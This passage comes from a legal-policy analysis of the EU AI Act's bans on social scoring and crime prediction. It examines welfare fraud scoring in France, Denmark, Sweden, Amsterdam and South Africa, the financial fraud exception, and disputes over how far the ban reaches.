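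The prohibition covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. The Commission warns that an authority cannot avoid it by adding a token fact to a profile, because any other element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The Act expressly exempts AI systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. For example, police may have records of two suspects trying to buy weapons on the dark web, and use AI to combine these with number plate data. Such a system is lawful, though it is high-risk if the police use it.

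In a less convincing example, the Commission exempts a tool that helps a judge decide whether to detain someone before trial, using data including the person's age group, income and employment status. The accusation may rest on facts, but being unemployed is not evidence that someone will reoffend. The exemption is defensible only if the judge actually decides on other grounds.

The prohibition does not cover predictions about places, such as where burglaries are likely, unless the system uses the place to assess a person who lives there. It does not cover predictions about companies. It normally does not cover private firms that check customers to protect their own business, but it can cover a bank that is legally required to screen for money laundering if the bank uses data that the law does not provide for.

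The crime prediction ban also does not cover administrative offences, including irregularities in tax or public spending. It probably would not have applied to the childcare model, because the model looked for incorrect applications and the benefits office had no powers of criminal investigation, although it could pass suspected fraud to the service that did. However, an authority cannot avoid the ban just by calling a crime an administrative offence, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law. Courts look at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, whatever national law calls it.

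### Choosing tax returns for inspection

The Commission illustrates how the bans on crime prediction and social scoring overlap with the example of a tax authority that uses an AI tool on every tax return to predict criminal tax offences. The tool relies on a profile that includes double nationality, place of birth, number of children and opaque inferences that are hard to verify. It normally breaches the crime prediction ban because no fact links any of the taxpayers to a crime. It also breaches the social scoring ban because data from unrelated contexts lead to unfavourable treatment.

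Small changes to the tool bring it under one prohibition and not the other.

| What the tool predicts, and from what | Crime prediction ban | Social scoring ban |
|---|---|---|
| Tax crimes, from birthplace, second nationality and number of children | Applies | Applies |
| Ordinary mistakes in returns, from the same data | Does not apply | Applies |
| Tax crimes, from a profile of income and property alone | Probably applies | Probably does not apply |
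| Involvement in a tax crime, to help an inspector who already has proof of a hidden account | Does not apply | Does not apply, if the data are relevant and the treatment proportionate |

In the second row, the tool doesn't predict a crime, but the person still faces an inspection because of unrelated data. In the third, the data are relevant to tax and an inspection is a mild consequence, so the social scoring ban is unlikely to apply. But owning two houses is not evidence of a crime, and the prediction still rests solely on a profile.

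Under Article 5(1)(d), one solid fact about a crime can make a prediction lawful, because the prediction no longer rests solely on a profile. The social scoring ban does not include the word "solely", so adding solid facts does not make a tool lawful if it also selects people by unrelated data.

A tax authority can avoid most of this risk by comparing returns with facts it already holds. If an employer reports paying someone €52,000 and the person declares €38,000, the difference is a good reason to inspect that return, and the person's birthplace adds nothing. Authorities can check whether benefit claims are correct in the same way, and the Commission accepts that they may use relevant, lawfully collected data to do so.

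Even with relevant data, a model can reproduce officials' old suspicions. Suppose two groups of taxpayers each file 10,000 returns, and 5% of each group's returns contain errors. Inspectors distrust the first group, so they check 4,000 of its returns and only 1,000 of the second group's. They find 200 errors in the first group and 50 in the second. A model that counts unchecked returns as correct would learn error rates of 2% for the first group and 0.5% for the second, and would send inspectors to the first group even more often the next year. If the inspectors also checked 1,000 randomly chosen returns from each group, they would find about 50 errors in each and could correct the model.

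## Fraud scores in welfare agencies

Benefit rules are complicated and people's circumstances change, so welfare agencies have good reason to check what recipients tell them. They cannot inspect everyone, so many use a score to choose whom to check. In one of the European Commission's examples, a welfare agency estimates how likely people on household allowances are to commit fraud. The agency breaks the ban on social scoring if its estimate uses a spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. It may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to allocating the benefit. In a similar example about student housing grants, the Commission objects to the use of internet connections, family status and level of education. The objection to family status is a little surprising, because a student with a child may well qualify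 for a larger grant.

A footnote to the household allowance example ends with the stray words "Familiales (CNAF)", apparently left over from a reference to the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales, the French family benefits agency. CNAF has scored its recipients since 2010, and its score is now one of the best documented in Europe.

### How the French score works

Each month CNAF's local offices pay family benefits, housing aid, minimum income and other support to 13.8 million households. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the offices made 31.5 million checks in 2024, 92% of them automatic comparisons with data from other bodies, such as the employment service. CNAF's data-mining score led to 166,000 checks, less than 1% of the total but almost half of all on-site visits. Only 7% of these score-based checks ended in a finding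 of fraud. CNAF says the score is meant to detect errors, intentional or not.

The version in use since January 2026 is a logistic regression. CNAF built it from 12,000 files that it had selected at random and checked for an annual survey. Of these, 18% contained an overpayment of at least €600 in total, lasting at least six months. The score estimates the chance that a household's file contains such an overpayment. Because the sample was random, it did not reflect inspectors' past suspicions, unlike the data used for the tax model in the earlier example. CNAF also leaves the model unchanged for several years, so the results of score-based checks do not feed back into it.

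CNAF kept a sensitive variable only if benefits law could explain its link with overpayments. It therefore dropped sex and address. It also dropped nationality, even though foreign nationals must meet special conditions that can lead to overpayments. It excluded logins to its website, phone calls to its offices, and past checks or disputes.

CNAF uses two models, because the state began filling in recipients' income declarations with payroll data in late 2024 and early 2025. The model for the months before that change has 17 variables, and the model for the months since has 11. Each variable multiplies the odds of an overpayment. The table applies the newer model's published multipliers to invented households, assuming a household with a multiplier of 1 on every variable has a 5% chance of a large overpayment.

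| Household | Multipliers | Chance of a large overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Two earners with at least twice the minimum wage and under €200 a month in benefits | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 2% |
| Every multiplier is 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Low-paid single worker with €500 a month in benefits, €200 of it an in-work supplement, who went on and off minimum income twice in two years | 1.8 × 2.0 × 1.8 = 6.48 | 25% |
| The same worker, after correcting the prefilled income downwards at least twice | 6.48 × 2.9 = 18.8 | 50% |

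The last multiplier applies when the corrections average more than €150 a month and the unit responsible has not verified them. CNAF justifies it on the grounds that 48% of such files in its sample had a large overpayment. But the sample predates the prefilled forms, so nobody in it had corrected one. CNAF apparently used people who had declared less than the payroll records showed instead. People who dispute an official figure may be right more often than people who left income out.

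The model also does not target households that receive too little, although a quarter of the money the offices corrected in 2024 was owed to recipients. CNAF says it focuses on overpayments because 60% of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments.

### Who gets inspected

CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of the agency's ethics committee, examines how the score affects single-parent families. Of these families, 31% have a large, lasting overpayment, compared with 18% of all recipients, and they account for 27% of such overpayments. These figures imply that single-parent families make up about 16% of recipients.

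| Group of households | Share who are single-parent families |
|---|---|
| All recipients | about 16% |
| Recipients with a large, lasting overpayment | 27% |
| Highest 5% of scores, model for months since prefilling | 40% |
| Highest 5% of scores, model for months before prefilling | 43% |
| Highest 1% of scores, previous version of the score | 49% |

Single parenthood is not a variable in the model. Almost all single-parent families are in the same category as single people without children, which has a multiplier of 1. Single-parent families score highly because they more often have several of the other characteristics, such as a low income and several benefits at once. The gap between them and other households grows at the top of the list, where households have more of those characteristics. If the offices inspected households in proportion to their overpayments, a single-parent family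 would be about twice as likely to face an inspection as another household. Under the previous version of the score, it was about five times as likely to be in the top 1%.

The working group expected single parents to make up about half of the inspected households if the offices inspected the 1% of files with the highest scores (138,000), and 40–43% if they inspected the top 5% (690,000). CNAF can thus reduce single parents' share of inspections by inspecting more people. It intends to make more score-based checks, because prefilled forms have made many other checks unnecessary.

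Inspectors choose from a list sorted from highest score to lowest, and they inspect nearly all of the top 1%. Yet under the previous version, 37% of the files that scored 0.9 or more were not inspected in the next twelve months. The working group took this as a sign that the decisions were not automatic. But some of those households had probably just been inspected, and CNAF did not allow a new score-based check within 12 or 18 months of the last one, which weakens this evidence.

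### The challenge before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024 fifteen organisations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul CNAF's refusal to abandon the score (La Quadrature du Net, *Application instituting proceedings*, 2024). Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), they want the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

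La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief from February 2026, relies first on Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA. The claimants argue that calculating the score is itself an automated decision because it determines whom the offices inspect. By their account, CNAF replies that only a formal administrative act can be a decision, and that the score does not affect people significantly enough. The claimants answer that a score with no significant effect on selection would be useless, which would make processing everyone's data for it unlawful anyway.

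That answer does not quite work, because a score can strongly affect who is inspected even if the inspection itself has little effect on most people. The court would still have to decide whether an inspection affects someone as seriously as a refused loan. A sworn agent's home visit is more likely to meet that standard than a request for three payslips.

The claimants also allege discrimination. French law prohibits discrimination on 26 grounds, including vulnerability due to a person's economic situation, a ground that EU law does not cover. CNAF concedes that its score targets low-income households more than better-off ones, but considers this unavoidable because income determines most of the benefits. The claimants argue that using income to calculate a benefit harms nobody, while using it to select people for inspection treats them worse. This distinction is sound, but it does not settle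 whether the selection is justified.

CNAF's other defence is that every way of choosing whom to inspect puts pressure on somebody. Households with no income would face more inspections under random selection than they do now, because they make fewer mistakes in declaring income. But random selection gives every household the same chance of inspection, so a household could hardly call it discrimination.

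The claimants have also submitted an internal CNAF study of all recipients in 2024. In the study, families who receive an allowance for a disabled child are overrepresented in the top 5% of scores under both the old and new models, even though the new model does not use disability benefits as a variable. CNAF told the court that the study was not reliable or significant. La Quadrature du Net has also raised sex discrimination, and most single parents are women.

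CNAF published the code of the new score on 15 January 2026 and five days later submitted a brief defending the secrecy of its code. In February it had still not released the version in use when the case began. The member of parliament Couturier writes in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF* that an even earlier version added weights between −0.81 and +0.89 and converted the total into a score from 0 to 1.

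The court had not ruled when the claimants filed their February brief, and La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in the spring. Parliament could also end the practice before the court rules. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would make checks random unless there were facts suggesting fraud.

The case does not depend on the AI Act, and the ban might not apply to the French score at all, because it is unsettled whether a logistic regression counts as AI. CNAF seems to think it doesn't, since it wrote in its note that its rules for algorithms could later be extended to projects that use AI. It chose regression because people can understand it, so the most transparent option may fall outside the Act. If the Act does apply, the score probably doesn't meet the unrelated-context condition, because the data come almost entirely from benefit files and concern facts that affect the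 benefits. The remaining question would be whether the inspections, which are themselves unfavourable treatment, are justified and proportionate.

### Inspecting 4,000 people without cause

Suppose an agency has 100,000 recipients, 3,000 of whom are overpaid. Its score selects 5,000 people for inspection, 1,000 of whom are overpaid. The table compares this with random inspections.

| Method | Inspections | Overpaid people found | People inspected without cause |
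|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Random choice | 5,000 | 150 | 4,850 |
| Random choice, until inspectors find 1,000 | about 33,300 | 1,000 | about 32,300 |

The strongest argument for the score is that inspectors using it bother fewer people who have done nothing wrong, as the last column shows. It also saves money. If an inspection costs €100 and the average overpayment is €1,200, inspections guided by the score cost €500,000 and recover up to €1.2 million. Random inspections cost the same and recover at most €180,000.

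Those figures justify having a score, but whether the treatment is proportionate depends on what the agency does to the 4,000 people who were entitled to their benefits. If it sends them a letter asking for a payslip, most lose an hour. If it stops a benefit of €800 for a month while it checks, it withholds €3.2 million from them, far more than it recovers from the others. The agency should therefore keep paying until it has found a problem. It should visit people's homes only if documents leave a real doubt, and it should reclaim only the excess, whereas the Dutch childcare benefits office reclaimed the whole benefit.

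The agency should also look at how the 4,000 inspections of correctly paid people are spread. Suppose 20,000 of the recipients are single parents, of whom 1,000 are overpaid, and that 2,000 of the other 80,000 are overpaid. The score selects 2,500 people from each group, of whom 500 have been overpaid, so one selection in five is correct for both groups. But it selects 2,000 of the 19,000 correctly paid single parents (10.5%) and 2,000 of the 78,000 other correctly paid recipients (2.6%), which makes a correctly paid single parent about four times as likely to be inspected.

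If the same people score highly every year, they face the same questions every year unless the agency sets a minimum gap between inspections. CNAF planned to lengthen its gap to 24 months starting in March 2026. The agency could also choose 4,000 people by score and 1,000 at random. If one in five of those chosen by score were still overpaid, inspectors would find about 830 overpaid people, compared with 1,000 if all 5,000 were chosen by score. But everyone would have some chance of an inspection, and the agency would learn how often people it would not usually inspect are overpaid.

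The advantage of a score over random checks also depends on how rare overpayments are. In the French random sample, 18% of files had a large overpayment, so even a perfect score could find only about five and a half times as many as random checks. The claimants dispute that CNAF's score works well enough and say CNAF must prove that it does. CNAF has promised to compare the score's results with those of random selection and of inspecting the households that receive the most money. If a simpler method did almost as well, it would be hard to justify scoring 13.8 million households every month. CNAF reports that it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but this total doesn't measure the score's performance, because the score accounted for only 26% of the frauds that the offices detected in 2024.

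An agency can also prevent some overpayments without inspections if the state fills in recipients' wages, because recipients then cannot forget to report them. An agency that could do this but inspects poor households instead has a weak case that its inspections are proportionate.

### Denmark's models and Amnesty's claim

Amnesty International argued in *Coded Injustice* (2024) that Denmark's system for detecting benefit fraud is probably social scoring within the meaning of the AI Act. Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays most Danish benefits, used up to 60 models to select people for fraud checks. Amnesty objected to two in particular. "Really Single" estimated whether people who claimed to live alone had a partner, partly from living arrangements that it treated as unusual. "Model Abroad" prioritized recipients with strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area for investigation.

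The agency rejected Amnesty's conclusion but, by Amnesty's account, did not properly explain why. It also gave Amnesty only redacted documents and refused a joint audit with full access to its code and data. This would put the agency in a weak position in an inspection under the Act, where the Commission expects the agency to show that its practice is justified.

Amnesty published its report three months before the ban took effect. The Commission's guidelines came out after the report, and they strengthen the claim against Model Abroad. Moving abroad can end a person's right to a benefit, so a record showing that someone has left Denmark is relevant. Citizenship or family ties are much weaker evidence that someone has left, and they resemble the Commission's example of a spouse's nationality.

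The claim against Really Single is harder to assess. Single parents and single pensioners in Denmark get higher rates, so the agency has to know whether someone lives alone. The difficulty is deciding which living arrangements count as unusual. Amnesty pointed to married people who live apart because one of them is disabled, and to migrant families with several generations in one home. An address register can show that three adults share a flat without showing whether two of them are a couple. The model can therefore meet the prohibition's condition of disproportionate treatment even if its data are relevant, especially if investigators then examine people's private lives.

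An authority would have to examine each of the 60 models separately. Some may only compare two registers, and a comparison that follows fixed rules set by people is not AI under the Commission's definition. Amnesty's claim about the whole system is therefore too broad if it means that every model is prohibited.

### Sweden's random comparison group

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, used machine learning to select for investigation parents who had claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. Parents can make mistakes in these claims, for instance by claiming a whole day after working half of it. In November 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a test of the system. Their data covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The system had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen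 the other 1,047 at random.

The random group makes this a much better test than a count of whom the system selected. It shows how often parents in each group make mistakes, and so whether the system selected some groups more often than their mistakes would explain. The journalists found that the system disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. It was also worse at finding men and high earners who had claimed wrongly. The data were seven years old by then, so they cannot show how later versions performed.

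Försäkringskassan answered that the system complied with Swedish law and declined to give details because they could help people evade checks. The Social Insurance Inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the selection did not ensure equal treatment, a finding Försäkringskassan disputed. Without the list of variables, nobody outside the agency can check whether the system meets the unrelated-context condition.

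The Swedish case also shows why an inspection alone can be serious. According to Amnesty, the cases with the highest scores went to investigators who started by suspecting criminal intent. They could look through a parent's social media, ask schools and banks for information, and interview neighbours. A parent they cleared would eventually get the benefit, but the neighbours would still know about the investigation.

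### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

Amsterdam tried to build a score, called Smart Check, that would not discriminate. The city wanted it to replace some of its caseworkers' judgement about which social assistance applications to investigate. *MIT Technology Review*, working with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, described the experiment in June 2025.

The developers trained a model on about 3,400 earlier investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets, the number of addresses on file and whether the person had claimed benefits before. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, because a postcode can indicate a person's ethnic origin. They chose a type of machine learning that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score.

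When Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model on past cases, it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Its developers reweighted the training cases so that the groups counted more evenly. The city then tried the model for three months in 2023 on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000.

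The failure has at least two possible explanations. Caseworkers chose the earlier investigations, whereas CNAF used a random sample, so the model may have learned whom caseworkers used to suspect. The pilot was also too small to measure small differences well. If the city had wrongly flagged 60 of 400 women and 45 of 400 men, the gap could easily have been chance, and another correction might then have adjusted the model to random variation.

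Smart Check would probably have been lawful, because its data were clearly connected to the right to assistance and an applicant who was wrongly flagged mostly faced more questions. The ban does not depend on whether a better score was possible. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check anyway. After the pilot showed no gain in accuracy, the city would have struggled to justify even a small additional burden.

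| System | Is it AI under the Act? | Are the data related to the benefit? | What a high score leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| French family benefits | Unsettled, as it is a regression | Almost all are | A check of documents or a visit |
| Danish Really Single | Depends on how the agency built it | Partly | An investigation of living arrangements |
| Danish Model Abroad | Depends on how the agency built it | Foreign ties are doubtful | Priority for a fraud investigation |
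| Swedish child sickness benefit | Yes | The agency has not disclosed them | An investigation, possibly of intent |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Yes | Yes | Questions before the first payment |

### The exception for financial fraud

A fraud-scoring system that falls outside the ban may still be high-risk. Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The next item covers AI that assesses creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

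The AI Act's exception for detecting financial fraud lets a bank use AI to notice that someone has used the same card in Lisbon and Helsinki within an hour, without taking on the high-risk duties. A welfare agency cannot rely on this exception, because it belongs to the item on credit. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but never those that profile people. A fraud score profiles people, so this exemption does not cover it even if the agency uses it only to select people for a check and not to decide their benefits. A score used to send inspectors to reclaim money is therefore probably high-risk, though the Act's wording leaves some doubt.

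The exception removes a fraud-scoring system from the high-risk list, but the ban on social scoring still applies. Suppose a bank uses AI to block customers' accounts because they have friends on a social network who once committed fraud. The friends' conduct has no apparent connection with the customers' payments, and losing an account is a serious consequence. The practice would probably be prohibited, even though the bank has none of the duties that come with high-risk systems.

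The scope of "financial fraud" is also unclear. It clearly includes stolen cards and forged loan applications. A lender might try to include customers who exaggerated their income, and then treat an ordinary credit score as a fraud score. Recital 58 of the Act suggests a narrower reading, since it refers to systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services. A system that estimates whether a customer will repay is a credit score, even if the lender calls it a fraud score.

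A welfare agency will have to meet the high-risk duties, but the exception oddly exempts a bank from them, even if it freezes an innocent customer's wages. The bank still has to comply with the GDPR. If an authority suspects prohibited social scoring, the bank has to justify its system without the records that the high-risk rules would have required.

### South Africa's grant checks

A welfare agency fared much worse in South Africa's courts, even without a law on social scoring. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes the case. Since 2020 the state has paid a monthly Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 (about $23), to people with no income and no other grant. It automatically checks applicants against their bank accounts and government databases. From April 2022 people could apply only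 online. The automated result was in many cases final, and people could appeal only online too.

The number of grant recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government put the target group at about 18.3 million. These figures do not measure how many refusals were wrong, but the checks were clearly flawed because they could count any bank deposit as income. Someone could lose the grant after borrowing R500 from a cousin to buy food, or after receiving money on behalf of a neighbour without a bank account.

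In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank, challenged the grant's regulations in court, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants joined the case. In January 2025 the High Court ruled several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

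The EU's ban would probably not have stopped these checks. A program that refuses everyone with a deposit follows a rule that people wrote, so it is not AI under the Commission's definition. Bank deposits are also closely related to whether someone has an income. Yet the checks had a harsher effect than the French score, because in France an inspector looks at the file before anyone loses money.

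The South African judges could consider that effect directly, because the constitution gives people a right of access to social assistance. They did not have to establish what kind of software the agency used or which part of life its data came from. Gaffley does not consider automated checks unlawful in themselves, and a corrected check could ask the applicant where a deposit came from before refusing the grant.

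## Disputes over how far the ban reaches

Lawyers disagree about how many everyday scores the ban prohibits. Some think courts could use it against a large share of AI scoring. Others think its terms are too vague for anyone to say what it covers, and that lawmakers would do better to regulate scores than to ban them. No known court ruling has settled the disagreement.

### The case for a broad reading

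Genicot finds it hard to imagine an AI-based score of an individual that falls outside the Act's definition of a social score. The definition covers "social behaviour", a term the Act does not define. Someone's comments on social media surely count, but it is hard to say whether their browsing history does. This hardly matters because the definition also covers "personal characteristics", which include almost any fact about someone. That term may even be broader than "personal data" in the GDPR, since it doesn't require the person to be identifiable.

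If so, a score can be unlawful only because of how it is used. Reusing a score in another field can break the ban, but Genicot argues that using it within its own field can too. Recital 31 protects evaluation for a specific purpose, while the article itself prohibits unjustified or disproportionate treatment whatever the purpose. For example, if a bank used payment data to assess credit and refused everyone who had ever paid a bill one day late, a court could still find the refusals disproportionate.

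For the person scored, this makes the ban a companion to Article 22 of the GDPR, with the advantage that it has no exceptions.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | The ban on social scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | AI systems only |
| Human involvement | Covers only decisions that are solely automated | Can apply even if a person makes the final decision |
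| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | Unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
| Exceptions | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent | None |

If a lender asks applicants to agree to an automated decision based on their phone contacts, their explicit consent can satisfy Article 22, as long as they can request human review. Consent doesn't satisfy the ban, though, and neither does adding a reviewer if the score still largely determines the result. Genicot also prefers the ban to the high-risk duties, which leave providers and deployers to identify and reduce risks themselves.

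Genicot slightly overstates the ban's reach by leaving out the words "over a certain period of time", which exclude one-off ratings. Genicot also understates it by assuming that an AI system must adapt after deployment, whereas the Commission treats adaptiveness as optional. The possible exclusion of logistic regression would matter more than either point, since much credit and welfare scoring uses it.

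Genicot's reading fits the final text better than a narrower one based on the Act's history. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission contrasted scoring within one field with a general assessment of people's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity" in all areas of life. The preamble to the Commission's 2021 proposal still described social scoring as being "for general purpose". A company could argue from this history that lawmakers meant to ban only general ratings. But lawmakers deleted "for general purpose" and kept two alternative conditions, either of which can apply to a score with a single purpose.

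### Is the wording too vague?

A sceptic can accept Genicot's account of the definition but draw the opposite conclusion. If almost all behaviour is social, the word "social" excludes almost nothing, and an authority could apply the ban to most scores or to hardly any.

The definition is broad, but that does little harm if the conditions that follow it are narrow. The GDPR defines profiling just as broadly and still works, because its restrictions depend on what an organisation does with the profile. The broad definition does make more work for companies, since a bank and a dating site both have to go through the conditions before they know whether the ban applies to them. Keeping the word "trustworthiness" would have spared many of them this work, but it would also have let a municipality avoid the ban by calling its rating a "participation index".

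The requirement of unfavourable treatment does not narrow the ban much either, because any ranking puts somebody last. Suppose a ride-hailing platform has 20 airport trips, 100 drivers want them, and an AI system gives them to the drivers it rates highest, leaving the other 80 with worse work. The platform cannot reply that it only rewards good drivers, because the European Commission accepts that preferring some people can mean treating the others less favourably. So the requirement mostly excludes scores that nobody acts on.

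The 80 drivers still have no case unless the data come from an unrelated context or the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate. Ratings and airport trips both concern driving, so the remaining question is whether the treatment is proportionate. Suppose each driver has only 40 ratings, and the platform gives every airport trip to drivers with an average of 4.9 and none to those with 4.8. One passenger in a bad mood might account for that difference. Sharing the trips among everyone above 4.7 would be much easier to defend.

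### When are two contexts related?

The word "unrelated" faces a more serious objection, because relatedness is a matter of degree. Given enough data, a model can find a connection between almost any two facts. Data from social networks, for instance, can help predict whether people repay loans. If a statistical connection were enough to make data related, the condition would never prohibit an accurate score. The February 2025 Gulf Times news report *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* summed up the ban as covering "personal data unrelated to risk". On that reading, a lender could count overdue library books, because they may well be related to risk.

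The sceptic concludes that the question is whether society has good reason to keep certain data out of a decision, even when using the data would improve it. The same question arises in university admissions, where an applicant's family background may predict their grades, but that does not settle whether an admissions office should count it for the applicant, against them or not at all.

This is partly right, but the Act compares contexts, and whether two contexts are related depends on more than correlation. The Commission also considers the purpose of the evaluation and what people can reasonably expect. Both reflect social rules about who may use which facts, and most people know many of those rules without statistics. Few would be surprised if a bank looked at their missed loan payments, but most would object if it looked at their friends' payments. The test works badly only where expectations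 are unsettled, as when landlords look at credit records.

Sector laws help most in those cases, because lawmakers have already decided what the word "unrelated" leaves open. The Consumer Credit Directive excludes data from social networks, however well it predicts repayment. China does something similar in its social credit system. Since 2021, its National Credit Information Center has maintained two catalogues, which it updates every year. One lists the data allowed in public credit assessments, and the other lists the permitted rewards and penalties.

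A company can read a list before it builds anything, and the public can argue about each entry. Drafters, however, cannot foresee every variable. Section 37a of the German data protection act excludes addresses but not the hour of an application, so a nurse could be refused a loan because of when she applied. A government can also put an unfair item on a list. The ban is a useful backstop against both problems, so there is no need to choose between lists and an open test.

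| Field | What the sector law does | What remains for the ban's open test |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | Limits lenders to relevant financial data and excludes some sources | Variables the law doesn't mention, and penalties that are too severe |
| Platform work | Names data that platforms may not process | Other data, and disproportionate exclusion |
| Car insurance | Sets no list of permitted data | Nearly everything |
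| Renting | Sets no list of permitted data | Nearly everything |

The complaint about vagueness is therefore fairly weak for lenders, who can mostly look up how an authority would view a credit score. It is much stronger for car insurers and for landlords, who have to guess.

### Proportionality and circularity

Proportionality can also be criticized as depending on who is judging, but some cases are easy. The Dutch benefits office could reclaim €14,400 over a mistake worth €96, which is hard to justify under any version of proportionality. European courts have applied the principle to police powers, taxes and professional bans for decades without a formula.

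Companies have to judge proportionality in advance, under the threat of a very large fine. They face the same problem under competition law, where the Court of Justice has upheld fines under broadly worded rules when the company could have foreseen the result, if necessary by taking legal advice. Under the same approach, if a company broke the ban in a truly novel case, an authority could order it to stop and impose a small fine or none. Article 99 of the Act already requires authorities to consider how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional or negligent.

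Another complaint is that Recital 31 can be read as circular. Under the recital, the ban should not affect lawful evaluation, which adds nothing if "lawful" includes compliance with the ban itself. The recital is not circular if "lawful" refers to other laws, such as those on credit or money laundering. On that reading, it gives useful guidance to lenders but almost none to landlords, who have no such detailed law to follow.

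Even for the lender, a practice that was lawful before AI is not necessarily lawful with it. A caseworker may lawfully compare ten facts by hand, but if an AI system compares 500 facts from six databases for the same decision, an authority would have to look again at where the data came from and what happens to people as a result.

### Two paragraphs about refugee camps

The Commission's guidelines can support either a narrow or a broad reading of the ban. They describe it as aimed at unacceptable practices that lead to unfair treatment, social control or surveillance, so the Future of Privacy Forum writes of a "high threshold". But the guidelines' analysis of the individual elements sets a low threshold, since even an extra inspection counts as unfavourable treatment.

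The passages on refugee camps are also hard to reconcile. The European Commission says that a system that uses camera and sensor recordings to predict who will abscond may be prohibited, but it accepts data on people's behaviour in camps as relevant to resettlement if the authorities follow migration law.

The two passages do not strictly contradict each other, since each depends on further conditions. But suppose the cameras record that a man left the camp on six nights. An authority could use this to judge whether he will abscond, or to move him down the list for resettlement. His absences are much more closely related to absconding than to his suitability for resettlement. If the only test were whether the contexts are related, the Commission should worry more about the resettlement decision, but it seems to worry more about the absconding score.

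Surveillance probably explains the difference. The Commission treats generalised surveillance as a sign that the ban's unrelated-context condition applies, and constant filming of a camp comes close to that. Migration law, by contrast, sets a procedure and a legal basis for resettlement decisions. If that is the reason, a resettlement score built from the camera footage should be just as suspect as the absconding score. The guidelines do not say so, but an asylum authority would be unwise to assume that it can safely use the footage for resettlement.

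In an open letter about the planned guidelines, EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, asked the Commission to name migration, along with employment, education, welfare and policing, as fields where prohibited social scoring is already common. It also wanted a strict limit on which data count as related to a context, and protection against proxies such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. The Commission's examples include welfare and employment, and in its tax and fraud examples it objects to the use of many of the same data. But it set no general limit on which data count as related, and it allows police to combine data from several contexts.

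The Commission seems to know that the line between high-risk and prohibited systems needs more work. In its consultation on high-risk systems, it asked whether the distinction needed clarifying, according to Access Now, a digital rights organisation that responded. The two categories can overlap, because a system on the high-risk list is still prohibited if it meets all the conditions of a ban.

### Would regulation work better than a ban?

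The complaints about wording reflect a policy argument that societies score people because some goods are scarce and selling them to the highest bidder would be wrong. During the worst weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, hospitals used scores to decide which patients would get a ventilator. Scores based on too little information can also be unfair, as traditional credit scoring is to young people and immigrants with no credit history. On this view, lawmakers should let AI scoring continue and address the risks that AI adds through data protection law, lists of permitted data, data quality audits and trials in which scores are only advisory.

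The ventilator example does not count against the ban, because doctors use medical facts to make a medical decision. The comparison with human judgement is a stronger objection. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City and estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 40% fewer people without increasing crime. A public body that replaces worse decisions with better ones has a good argument that the resulting treatment is justified. But if the data come from an unrelated context, the ban still applies, however badly officials decided before.

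That can harm applicants. Suppose a landlord's agency rejects 1,000 applicants because they have no rental or credit history. It then offers them a second review, in which an AI system assesses their shopping and phone habits, and accepts 500 of them. The second review leaves nobody worse off. But the 500 who fail it are treated less favourably than the 500 who pass, because of data from an unrelated context, so the ban would probably apply. If the agency stopped offering the review, all 1,000 would remain rejected.

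The best reply is that the agency could instead ask for proof of income or payments on an earlier sublet, or accept a guarantor. A second look is also unlikely to stay optional. Once landlords trust the phone data, an applicant who refuses to share them looks suspicious, and soon everyone has to hand them over. These replies are persuasive but not conclusive, because some of the 500 may have no payslip, no earlier sublet and no guarantor.

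The claim that existing law is enough has some support. The largest penalty so far for automated decisions about workers, Uber's fine of almost €825 million, came under the GDPR. But the GDPR's Article 22 has exceptions, and the Dutch data protection fines did not depend on what families had to repay. The duties for high-risk AI systems, which a regulatory approach would rely on, do not apply yet, so for now a narrow reading of the ban would leave people with little protection specific to AI.

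### A method for rating effects on rights

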